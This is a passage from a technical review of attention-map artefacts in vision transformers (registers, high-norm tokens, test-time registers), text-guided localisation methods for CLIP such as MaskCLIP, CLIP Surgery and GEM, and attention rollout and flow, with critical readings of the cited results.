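Adding registers raised LOST's CorLoc on VOC07 from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT III, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. For OpenCLIP, CorLoc fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Darcet and colleagues used OpenCLIP's value vectors for this test. The artefacts were visible in maps of its keys and queries but not of its values, so the matrix that produces the values seems to filter out whatever makes these tokens unusual. If so, a bright background patch in OpenCLIP's attention map may add less to the output than its attention weight suggests.

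### Testing the claims on other models

Two groups later repeated parts of this work. In *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) found high-norm tokens in DeiT III's Small model. Adding registers only partly reduced them and improved performance modestly. Baxevanakis and colleagues separately tested five claims on a wider set of models.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
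| Artefacts are high-norm tokens | Holds in DINOv2's ViT-G, but not for every bright patch in ViT-L's attention maps |
| Large models develop them | Yes, but so do small DeiT III and OpenCLIP models |
| They appear in redundant areas | Holds in DINOv2's ViT-G, DeiT III and OpenCLIP |
| They hold little local and much global information | Mostly holds in the same models |
| Registers remove the artefacts without hurting accuracy | Holds in DINOv2, the only family with public models of both kinds |

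Darcet and colleagues had already reported high-norm tokens in the Base models of DeiT III and OpenCLIP, and their size threshold applied to DINOv2, so the result on model size is less of a correction than it seems. Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that OpenCLIP's Base model has much higher norms than its Huge model, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a model needs checking.

The evidence that high-norm tokens hold global information is fairly consistent. ImageNet accuracy from a single patch token was 68.3 per cent for high-norm tokens and 50.0 for ordinary ones in DINOv2's ViT-G, 69.5 and 59.2 in OpenCLIP's Base model, and 79.0 and 69.2 in DeiT III's Medium model. In DINOv2's ViT-S, a control with no artefacts, the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms scored 57.0 and the others 55.6.

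The loss of local information is less certain outside DINOv2. In OpenCLIP's Base model, the position probe did poorly on both kinds of token. It was right 8.2 per cent of the time for high-norm tokens and 6.8 per cent for ordinary ones, although its average error was larger for the high-norm tokens. The loss is clearer in pixel reconstruction, where the error was 984 for high-norm tokens and 573 for the rest.

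The pattern does not hold in Swin and PVT, two designs that process the image at several resolutions. Swin's highest-norm tokens were slightly better than the others for reconstructing pixels. In one PVT model, the highest-norm tokens were worse for classification, and their positions could be predicted from them perfectly, as would happen if they always appeared in the same place. Registers address a problem of plain ViTs, and these results give no reason to expect the same benefit in other designs.

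### Moving the activations after training

Retraining a large model to clean up its maps is often impractical. Jiang and colleagues looked for the part of the network that creates the high norms and found it in the MLP. Fewer than 10 of the MLP's neurons in layer 6 of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 were consistently very active at the high-norm positions, and fewer than 25 in layer 17 of DINOv2's ViT-L. They call such neurons register neurons. Their method moves the activity of these neurons to an extra token:

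1. Find the high-norm positions in a set of images, using a cutoff on the norm.
2. Average each MLP neuron's activation over those positions, for the layers up to the point where the high norms form. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2).
3. Add one token to the input, with every entry set to zero.
4. During the forward pass, copy each selected neuron's highest activation to the new token, and set that neuron to zero at all other tokens.

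The new token then becomes the attention sink, and the bright patches disappear from the image without any change to the weights. Choosing random neurons instead had no such effect, even when Jiang and colleagues gave them the same high activations.

The researchers could also move the high norms to any patches they chose, and arranged them in the shape of a heart. The position of a bright patch therefore need not depend on what the image shows there. In another experiment, they moved the high norms onto words written across pictures to mislead CLIP. The words had misled CLIP on 50.5 per cent of the pictures, but now did so on 7.5 per cent. Covering the words in the image itself had about the same effect (7.6 per cent). This experiment gives stronger evidence than the probes did that a patch loses its own content when its token becomes a sink, because the researchers caused the change and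 saw its effect on CLIP's answer.

With this method, LOST performs nearly as well as it does with trained registers. The CorLoc figures below are for DINOv2's ViT-L, with the best choice of vectors and layer.

| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, without registers | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| With a test-time register | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| Trained with registers | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |

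The gain is about 21 points on the PASCAL sets and 16.5 on COCO, which leaves a gap of 0.4 to 2.4 points to trained registers. Since the first two rows use the same weights, high-norm tokens must account for most of LOST's poor performance with this model. They probably also contribute to TokenCut's low scores with DINOv2. OpenCLIP gains almost nothing (30.8 to 30.9 on VOC07), much as with trained registers.

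Cleaning up an attention map does not always produce a much better mask. When Jiang and colleagues turned DINOv2's class-token attention into masks, the test-time register raised the overlap with the true outlines only from 38.3 to 38.9 per cent. The model with trained registers scored lower, at 33.9 per cent, although it classified more pixels correctly. The test-time register helped OpenCLIP more, raising its overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent.

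### Storage or a place for spare attention?

Switching off the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. Jiang and colleagues then gave each attention head an extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent.

That result complicates the idea that high-norm tokens serve as working space. The extra key and value are the same for every image, so they can't store anything about the current one. Apparently this OpenCLIP model needs somewhere for attention to go, but doesn't need image-specific information there to classify well. The probes show that high-norm tokens contain global information, but not that the classifier uses it.

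For DINOv2's ViT-G, by contrast, Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, report experiments, described below, suggesting that the class token does depend on what the registers contain. The model's longest register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but a few huge entries dominate that figure, and the other entries can differ between images. Those differences may still affect attention, because each layer first rescales its tokens, which shrinks the huge entries relative to the others. The role of a sink may therefore differ between models.

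### Background patches that resemble the class token

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are only a late symptom of what they call lazy aggregation, in which the model spreads the object's meaning over the many background tokens. This is the easiest solution in training because image labels do not specify where the object is and attention lets information move between any two tokens.

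Their evidence comes from a different map, the patch score, which is the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the class token. They record how often the highest-scoring patch falls inside the object's bounding box. For convolutional networks, they use the average of all positions instead of the class token.

| Model | Highest patch score inside the box (%) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, supervised | 68.4 |
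| ViT, supervised | 42.7 |
| The same with registers | 41.5 |
| Convolutional network, DINO | 71.1 |
| ViT, DINO | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 39.8 |
| The same with registers | 37.6 |

The patches most similar to a ViT's class token tend to lie outside the object, if the boxes here are about as large as in Nishankar and colleagues' ImageNet images, where a random point would score about 61 per cent. Adding registers does not help, and DINO has the same bias even though it has no high-norm tokens. The score of a supervised ViT-B/16 also stayed between about 42 and 44 per cent throughout training, whereas DINOv2's high norms appeared only after a third of training.

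Attention maps don't necessarily share this bias, so they aren't interchangeable with patch-score maps. In bird photographs, the peak of DINO's class-token attention is on the bird more than 90 per cent of the time, even though its patch-score peak usually misses the object on ImageNet. The class token can gather information from the object and still end up more similar to background patches.

Shi and colleagues also masked parts of the input image. Masking the half of the patches with the highest scores, those most like the class token, did not lower the accuracy of a ViT-B/16, while masking the 70 per cent with the lowest scores lowered it by up to 60 points. This fits the claim that background tokens carry information from elsewhere. It does not show that the model needs those tokens to carry it, because masking a patch still leaves its token available.

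Results from two changes to the architecture support the proposed cause. Using 28-pixel patches, which leave fewer background tokens, raised the share of peaks inside the box from 44 to 52 per cent. Restricting every layer of a ViT-Small to attention within small windows raised it from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. Classification accuracy fell in both cases, from 62 to 55 per cent with the larger patches and from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent with windowed attention. Long-range attention evidently helps recognition as well as letting information spread into the background.

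Their remedy, LaSt-ViT, trains the network with a different way of forming the class vector. It smooths each final patch token along its entries and gives an entry a high stability score if smoothing changes it little compared with its size. For each entry j of the class vector, it then averages that entry over the K patches with the highest scores:

$$
c_j=\frac1K\sum_{i\in I_K(j)}x_{ij},\qquad\quad v_i=\sum_j \mathbf 1\{i\in I_K(j)\}
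$$

Here x_ij is entry j of patch i's token, and I_K(j) is the set of patches chosen for entry j. The vote count v_i is the number of entries that patch i contributes to, and it can be drawn as a map.

The high norms disappeared, and the share of peaks inside the box rose to 55.1 per cent for the supervised ViT, 50.1 for CLIP and 69.7 for DINO. With a threshold on the patch score, the DINO version reached a CorLoc of 64.4 on VOC07, between the scores of LOST and TokenCut on the original DINO.

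Shi and colleagues justify the smoothing by saying that object patches vary less along the entries of their vectors. But the order of those entries is normally arbitrary, so smoothness along them is meaningless until training makes it meaningful. In their comparison on a text-trained model, taking the largest value of each entry over all patches raised the segmentation score on PASCAL VOC from 10.7 to 71.9, and the best version of their method reached 75.9. Selecting patches separately for each entry may therefore matter more than the selection rule, although their method also classified better than taking the largest values (56.2 against 53.1 per cent).

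### When a clean map leaves out most of the story

The patch-only attention map assumes that the class token gets its content from the patches in the last layer. In a model with registers, the attention output for the class token has two parts:

$$
o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_j v_j
$$

The map shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese measured how much this leaves out in the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. On COCO photographs, the class token's last-layer attention went mainly to the patches in the small models and shifted towards the registers in ViT-L and ViT-G. In ViT-G, the split varied widely between images, and in some the patches received almost none of the class token's attention.

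A large weight can still have a small effect, so Lappe and Giese also changed the computation. They set the last layer's attention to the registers to zero, which leaves an output based on the patches, and then did the reverse. They compared each output with the unaltered one using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors give the same pattern of similarities between images:

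$$
\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}
$$

Each row of X and Y is one image's vector minus the mean over all images. A value of 1 means the patterns match. For the two smaller models, the patch-only output was almost perfectly aligned with the full output. This alignment was lower in larger models, and in ViT-G the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was.

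Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the partial outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. They take this as proof that the class information doesn't come from the patches. The test alone can't prove that, because a classifier trained on the full output could also fail if the patches held the same information in a different form. The CKA result makes this explanation less likely, since rotating all the vectors does not affect it.

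In one example, the map from ViT-G with registers has none of the bright spots seen in the map without registers. But the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full attention output is −0.0092, so the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for every image.

Removing the registers would not solve the problem. The class token also keeps its previous content through the residual connection, which attention maps don't show. In ViT-G without registers, this content is much larger than what the patches add in the last layer, and the class token is already close to its final state before that layer. The part that comes only from the patches again matched the output poorly in the larger models.

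The image patches still had influence, because the registers and the class token got their information about the image from them in earlier layers. The last-layer map of a large model does not show this earlier transfer, which fits Rammohan and colleagues' finding that ViT-G's attention locates objects best several layers before the last. Lappe and Giese recommend that future models do without both registers and a class token in the hidden layers, but they did not train such a model, so how much accuracy this would lose is unknown.

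### Choosing a remedy

Besides leaving a bright patch out of the picture, one can mask it inside the model so that no token can attend to it. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found two or three natural sinks per image in CLIP's ViT-L/14. When they masked the strongest one from layer 9 onwards, another token took its place by layer 13, and masking that one produced yet another. Masking works better in the last few layers, where it cleaned up the patch features and brought modest gains in other tasks. Lu and colleagues count a patch as a sink if it gets more of the class token's attention than the class token gives itself, measured at layer 13 in CLIP and layer 20 in DINOv2's ViT-L.

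The remedies differ most in which model the cleaned map describes.

| Remedy | Change to the model | What the cleaned map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the patch out of the picture | None | The original attention among the remaining patches |
| Mask the sinks in late layers | A few late attention steps | Where attention goes when the sinks are unavailable |
| Test-time register | Activations of a few neurons, plus one extra token | Attention to the patches in an edited model with nearly the same accuracy |
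| Trained registers | New weights and extra tokens | Attention to the patches in a different model |
| LaSt-ViT | New weights and a new class vector | How many entries of the class vector each patch supplied |

A description of where an existing model's attention went has to include the original map with its bright patches. A second map can leave these patches out if its caption gives the share of attention they held. A map from a retrained model cannot explain a decision the old model made, even if the two models are equally accurate.

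For finding objects with a large DINOv2 model, a test-time register gives most of the benefit without retraining. If you can still choose the model, the original DINO and DINOv2's ViT-S both avoid high-norm tokens. Unlike an attention map, LaSt-ViT's vote count has a direct arithmetic link to the class vector, but the final patch tokens it counts have already exchanged information with one another.

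With either kind of register, the caption should also report how much attention went to the extra tokens. For a large model, Lappe and Giese's patch-only test is worth repeating before using the map to discuss the output. The test needs only one change to the last layer. If the patch-only output differs greatly from the full one, the map covers only a small part of how the model formed its final representation.

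## Mapping a word in image-text models

CLIP can locate a "vehicle registration plate" in a photograph without any training on labelled plates. Its image encoder turns the class token's final vector into an image vector, and its text encoder turns the phrase into a text vector of the same length. The model's matching score is the cosine similarity of the two. The simplest map converts each final patch token in the same way as the class token and colours the patch by its similarity to the text vector. This map is poor in practice and often highlights everything except the object.

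### Why the simple map fails

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, scaled such maps from 0 to 100 and subtracted the average outside the object from the average inside it. The difference was −19.9 points for CLIP's ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, and it was negative for all five CLIP models on all four image sets they tried.

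CLIP's training matched only whole images to texts, and the patches' last-layer queries don't affect its score, just as they don't affect a classifier's answer. Zhou, Loy and Dai point out in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) that these queries were therefore never trained to gather information that matches a text.

This explains a noisy map better than a reversed one. Li and colleagues blame the last layer's query-key attention, which links patches to unrelated regions. They took the patch most similar to the text and found that most of its attention went to the background. That patch often lies in the background itself, so the test may overstate the problem. Shi and colleagues found that background patches tend to resemble the class token, which training pulls towards the text, and this may also be a cause.

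CLIP's convolutional versions show the same reversal, although their only attention layer is the pooling step at the end. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already traced the reversal to that step.

CLIP's patch tokens still separate objects from background. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding Everything* that these patches group about as well as those of the repaired versions described below, but the background patches are closer to the object's name than the object patches are. A repair therefore has to bring the object patches closer to the text.

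### MaskCLIP keeps only the values

The first repair, Zhou and colleagues' MaskCLIP, discards the queries and keys of the last layer. The class token's attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and the matrix applied to it afterwards is linear. Its dot product with a text vector t therefore splits into one term per token:

$$
t\cdot F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,\big(t\cdot F(v_i)\big)
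$$

F stands for the linear steps that follow. Training could therefore move the individual F(vᵢ) towards the text even though it did not use the final patch tokens. MaskCLIP compares each F(vᵢ) with the text directly. In a ViT the equation is only approximate, because it leaves out the residual connection, the MLP and the normalisation.

Zhou and colleagues labelled each patch with the class name whose text vector was most similar, then measured the mean intersection over union across classes. On the 59 classes of Pascal Context, ViT-B/16's score rose from 9.0 to 21.7 per cent.

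The results remain noisy, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) also notes. Smoothing the predictions over patches with similar keys raised the score to 23.9, but it can oversmooth, and in one picture it labelled every pixel "horse".

### Letting each patch gather from similar patches

CLIP Surgery, the method of Li and colleagues, does the smoothing inside the network. It replaces query-key attention with value-value attention, so each patch gathers mostly from patches whose value vectors resemble its own. Queries or keys can play the same role, which gives the general form, self-self attention:

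$$
Z=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{SS^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad S\in\{Q,K,V\},\qquad\quad M_i=\cos\big(F(z_i),\,t\big)
$$

The map M compares each patch's new vector zᵢ with the text.

Feeding the value-value outputs into further layers would disturb the network, so CLIP Surgery leaves the original path unchanged and runs a second path alongside it through the later layers. The second path sums the value-value outputs and skips the MLPs, because Li and colleagues found that the MLPs push features away from the correct text.

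An empty text also gives almost the same stray bright spots as a real class name. CLIP Surgery therefore subtracts the part of the map that many class names share. For a single phrase, it subtracts the part that the empty text produces.

| ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context | Contrast | Overlap with the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unaltered | −16.7 | 15.8 |
| With the second path | 31.2 | 43.5 |
| With the shared part subtracted as well | 34.3 | 46.3 |

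These overlaps are calculated for one named class at a time, so they are not comparable with MaskCLIP's 21.7. Using value-value attention in only the last layer gave most of the improvement, with a contrast of 29.1.

### GEM

The Grounding Everything Module (GEM), from Bousselham and colleagues, also runs a second path without MLPs, through the last four layers. In each layer, it does the following for the queries, the keys and the values separately:

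1. Project every token x with the layer's own matrix W and scale the result to length 1. Otherwise, tokens with long vectors would influence the others whether or not they were similar.
2. Replace each projected vector by a weighted average of all of them, with more weight on similar ones, and scale to length 1 again. This is the iteration, and GEM normally does it once.
3. Use the similarities of the resulting vectors as attention over the original values.

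$$
p^{(0)}=\operatorname{norm}(xW),\qquad p^{(k)}=\operatorname{norm}\!\Big(\operatorname{softmax}\big(p^{(k-1)}p^{(k-1)\top}/\tau\big)\,p^{(k-1)}\Big)
$$

$$
O=\operatorname{softmax}\big(p^{(K)}p^{(K)\top}/\tau\big)\,V,\qquad\quad \tau=\frac{\sqrt d}{\text{average length of } x}
$$

GEM then adds the three outputs O, halves the sum, and passes it on through the residual connection.

The temperature τ sets how similar two patches must be to share information. Suppose a patch has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, 0.9 with another patch on the same object and 0.1 with a background patch. At τ = 0.1 the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001. At τ = 1 they are 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18, so the background supplies almost a fifth of the result. Computing τ from the tokens avoids tuning it on labelled images.

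In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more iterations and higher temperatures both produced fewer, larger clusters. Results on real images fit this pattern. Two iterations worked best on PASCAL VOC, which has about 1.5 classes per image, and one iteration worked best on Pascal Context, which has almost five.

Bousselham and colleagues also compared the three projections without the extra iteration. The figures are mean intersection over union, in per cent, for CLIP's ViT-B/16.

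| Attention in the second path | VOC | VOC, with scaling and τ | Context | Context, with scaling and τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-value | 41.9 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Key-key | 43.9 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Query-query | 43.8 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| All three | 43.1 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 32.3 |

All of these versions score far higher than unaltered CLIP, which scores 10.4 and 7.7. The choice of projection changes the score by at most two points, whereas in LOST, keys scored 31 points higher than queries. LOST depended on a fixed cut-off at zero, but softmax uses only the differences between similarities.

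Bousselham and colleagues ran all the methods compared in the next table. For the first three image sets, the model has to choose among all the class names. For OpenImages V7, which has almost 6,000 labels, it maps only the names of things in the picture, and the score is based on marked points instead of full outlines. Of the four tests, OpenImages V7 is the closest to locating a given phrase.

| Method (ViT-B/16) | VOC | Context | ADE20K | OpenImages V7 |
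|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unaltered | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 27.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 42.0 |
| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |

GEM's VOC score seems to come from two iterations, although the paper reports one throughout. With one iteration the score is 45.5, which doesn't change the ranking.

OVSeg, a model trained with object masks, scores 94.5 on VOC but only 22.5 on OpenImages. Methods that need no retraining are therefore most useful for unusual names. GEM scores lower with CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder than with ViT-B/16 on VOC, Context and OpenImages.

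The wording of the phrase also matters. "Human body" highlighted a person and the body of a car, and "vehicle registration plate" highlighted the whole car as well as the plate. Asking separately for "vehicle" and "license plate" worked better.

### Sparse attention with entmax

Softmax gives every patch some weight, so even self-self attention mixes in a little background. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, replace it in the last layers with entmax, which can give a weight of exactly zero:

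$$
a_j=\big[(\alpha-1)\,s_j-\theta\big]_+^{\,1/(\alpha-1)}
$$

Here s_j is the score of token j, [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero, and θ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and α = 2 gives its sparsest version, sparsemax. The table shows entmax applied to the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example.

| Score | Softmax | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
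|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

A token always gets zero if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest. Zohra and colleagues mostly used α = 1.2, which makes this gap 5, so the change is mild. Their results on PASCAL VOC, with entmax in the last layer only, were as follows.

| Scores compared | ViT-B/16, softmax → entmax | ViT-L/14, softmax → entmax |
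|---|---|---|
| Query-key (CLIP's own) | 13.4 → 23.3 | 6.5 → 12.6 |
| Query-query | 33.2 → 42.6 | 6.1 → 17.5 |
| Key-key | 21.3 → 30.1 | 5.0 → 9.7 |
| Value-value | 45.3 → 42.5 | 24.6 → 30.9 |

Among the self-self projections, query-query raises the score the most, by 9.4 and 11.4 points. It also gives the largest gains on Pascal Context with both models and on ADE20K with ViT-B/16, where the score more than doubles from 5.7 to 12.9. Zohra and colleagues also average query-query and key-key attention, a combination they take from *SCLIP* (2023). On VOC with ViT-B/16, this gains slightly more than query-query alone (10.4 points).

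With ViT-B/16, value-value attention with ordinary softmax scores highest on all three image sets, even though other kinds of attention gain more from entmax, which makes this one worse. Zohra and colleagues explain that value-value attention already stays on the right class, so there is little to remove. They conclude that the gain from entmax is proportional to how much attention falls on other classes. It is plausible that the gain rises with this stray attention, but "proportional" is too strong, because CLIP's own attention is widely spread and gains only 0.4 points on ADE20K.

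Part of the gain comes from more concentrated attention. With CLIP's own attention and smaller input images, entmax raised the VOC score from 13.4 to 21.8, and softmax with a temperature of 0.5 raised it to 19.4. Removing the same number of tokens at random had no effect. The comparison includes only that one temperature, so a better one might match entmax.

The projections differ far more here than in GEM, probably because Zohra and colleagues kept the last layer's residual connection and MLP. In ViT-B/16, removing the residual connection alone raised the VOC score from 13.4 to 30.4 with CLIP's own query-key attention. In ViT-L/14, removing both the residual connection and the MLP raised it from 6.5 to 34.0, higher than any ViT-L/14 score in the table. In these tests, the content that the residual connection carries forward from earlier layers therefore lowers the score at least as much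 as query-key attention does.

### The map does not explain CLIP's score

All of these maps come from an altered forward pass, so they show what the patch vectors contain when read in a new way. They do not show how the unaltered model computed its score for the image, which is the same whichever map is drawn.

On Pascal Context, CLIP Surgery's second path moved the map's contrast from −16.7 to 31.2. The mean average precision of CLIP's predictions stayed at 47.09 per cent, because they still came from the original path. The same predictions therefore come with two nearly opposite maps, and looking better doesn't make one of them a better explanation of the predictions.

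Li and colleagues nevertheless present their method as an explanation of the original CLIP, on the grounds that it adds no training or new layers. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) also uses CLIP Surgery for what it calls feature attribution, relating images to the output of a model that encodes geographical locations. Reusing the original weights shows that the information was already in the network, but not that the score depended on it.

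In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection to similarity maps and compared CLIP Surgery with their own gradient-based method. CLIP Surgery did about as well as their method when they added pixels to an empty image in order of their map values, but it did poorly when they removed pixels from the full image. They attribute this to the map's nearly equal values across the whole object, which don't show which part to remove first.

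These methods can be defended on the grounds that they were meant to find objects. Zhou and colleagues wanted to segment images without labelled masks, and Bousselham and colleagues wanted to locate anything a phrase can name. For these purposes, overlap with the true outline is the right test, and a map that covers a whole dog is better than one that marks only the part CLIP relied on.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) makes such a map from gradients, leaving CLIP's forward pass unchanged. With OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, it scores 48.4 on OpenImages V7, compared with 49.9 for GEM. But it takes the gradients of scores computed from the average of each layer's tokens, so a good result on this benchmark doesn't establish what CLIP's own score depends on either.

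Even when it is used only to find objects, a map can mislead if the object is absent. The OpenImages test covers only objects that are in the picture, so it doesn't measure this error. After min-max scaling, a map for "zebra" has a brightest patch whether or not there is a zebra, so the unscaled similarities need to be compared with those from pictures known to contain no zebras.

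## Combining attention across layers

An attention map of the last layer shows which tokens the class token attended to, but not where the information in those tokens came from. Earlier layers mix information between tokens, so by the last layer the token at a dog's ear may contain a lot of information about the grass.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this problem in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. Above the third layer, the class token spread its attention almost evenly over the words, perhaps because the tokens all carried similar information by then. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) notes that patch tokens in vision transformers also become extremely similar with depth. It makes little difference which of two tokens gets the attention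 if they hold nearly the same content.

### Rollout, step by step

Rollout, the simpler of Abnar and Zuidema's two methods, treats a layer as attention plus the residual connection and ignores everything else. Let A be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads. The layer then turns the tokens X into X + AX, or (I + A)X, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so halving it gives weights that sum to one again. Multiplying these adjusted matrices over all L layers gives the rollout matrix R:

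$$
\hat A_\ell=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A_\ell,\qquad\quad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1
$$

The last layer's matrix is on the left of the product, and reversing the order would generally give a different map. The map is the class token's row of R, without its first entry. The formula in *GMAR* (2025) omits the halving. Leaving it out multiplies every entry of R by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of the patches or the picture after min-max scaling.

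Suppose a model has two layers, a class token and two patches. In the second layer, the class token's attention weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.2 for patch 1 and 0.6 for patch 2. The adjustment changes these weights to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the adjusted attention rows and the result.

| Row | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
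| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rollout, class token | 0.38 | 0.315 | 0.305 |

The last layer gives patch 2 three times as much weight as patch 1, but rollout gives the two patches about equal weight. Each rollout entry sums the weights of all paths from the final class token back to one input, and a path's weight is the product of the weights at each step. For patch 1, the sum is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.315. More than half of this comes through the class token itself, which attended mainly to patch 1 in the first layer, and the last layer's map does not include that earlier attention.

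The remaining 0.38 is the weight on the class token's starting vector. That vector is the same for every image, so this part of the row gives no information about the picture.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. It computes the largest flow the pipes could carry from the final class token to one input. In the example, each path can carry only as much as the smaller of its two weights. Patch 1 gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.55 and patch 2 gets 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45. The method computes each input's flow separately, so the values need not add up to one.

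To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the words of a sentence one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then correlated these changes with the attention values for 2,000 sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation at each layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
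| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods are far better than the attention weights. But the first layer's plain attention weights score 0.69, almost as high as the full rollout, so on this test much of the gain comes from going back to a layer where the tokens still stand for single words. The advantage also nearly vanished in a larger language model that judges the sentiment of sentences, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that the comparison included no other explanation methods and no benchmark on which relevance is known independently of the model.

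Attention flow did slightly better overall, but few people use it on images because it takes much more computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for attention flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second figure is about 466,000 times the first.

### What rollout assumes

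Averaging the heads weights them equally, although some heads in a layer track objects and others do not. *GMAR* instead weights the heads by their gradients. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image tokens. To study one head without assuming that the heads never mix, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix by the ordinary rollout of all the layers below it.

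The fixed half share for the residual connection is harder to justify. It comes from giving I and A equal weight, not from measuring how much the attention changes a token. If attention in the example supplied only a tenth of each token in the first layer and still half in the second, patch 2 would get 0.301 and patch 1 only 0.143. The near tie therefore depends on the assumed share. In DINOv2, learned factors scale the output of each attention block before the model adds it to the token, so the true share there is not one half.

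The half share also makes a token's own content fade quickly. Along the path that uses only the residual connections, a patch's weight halves at each layer, leaving 1/4,096 after 12 layers. An even share among 197 tokens would be about 20 times as large. Self-attention returns some weight to the patch, but rollout in a deep model still tends to mix the tokens.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. MLPs don't move information between tokens, but they can amplify or suppress what attention has brought in. Because every number in the product is zero or positive, rollout can't distinguish a patch that counts against the model's answer from one that supports it.

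### Weighting attention by the length of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for one of these omissions. Within a head, token j adds the vector α_ij f(x_j) to the output for token i, where α_ij is the attention weight and f includes both the value projection and the head's part of the output matrix. Their measure is the length of that vector:

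$$
\big\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\big\|=\alpha_{ij}\,\big\|f(x_j)\big\|,\qquad\quad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O
$$

In the second layer of the example, patch 1 has a weight of 0.2 and patch 2 a weight of 0.6. If patch 1's transformed value had a length of 4 and patch 2's a length of 1, their contributions would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the order would reverse.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to the language model BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives large attention weights to the token that separates two paragraphs, but the transformed value of this token is short, so it contributes little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also reduces the contribution of frequent words, mainly by shortening their values and hardly at all by lowering their attention weights.

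The separator resembles the attention sinks in vision transformers, so the correction may dim bright background patches that would otherwise have to be removed. This could work in OpenCLIP, for example, whose value vectors showed no artefacts. But Kobayashi and colleagues tested only language models, and a sink in a vision transformer might not have a short value vector.

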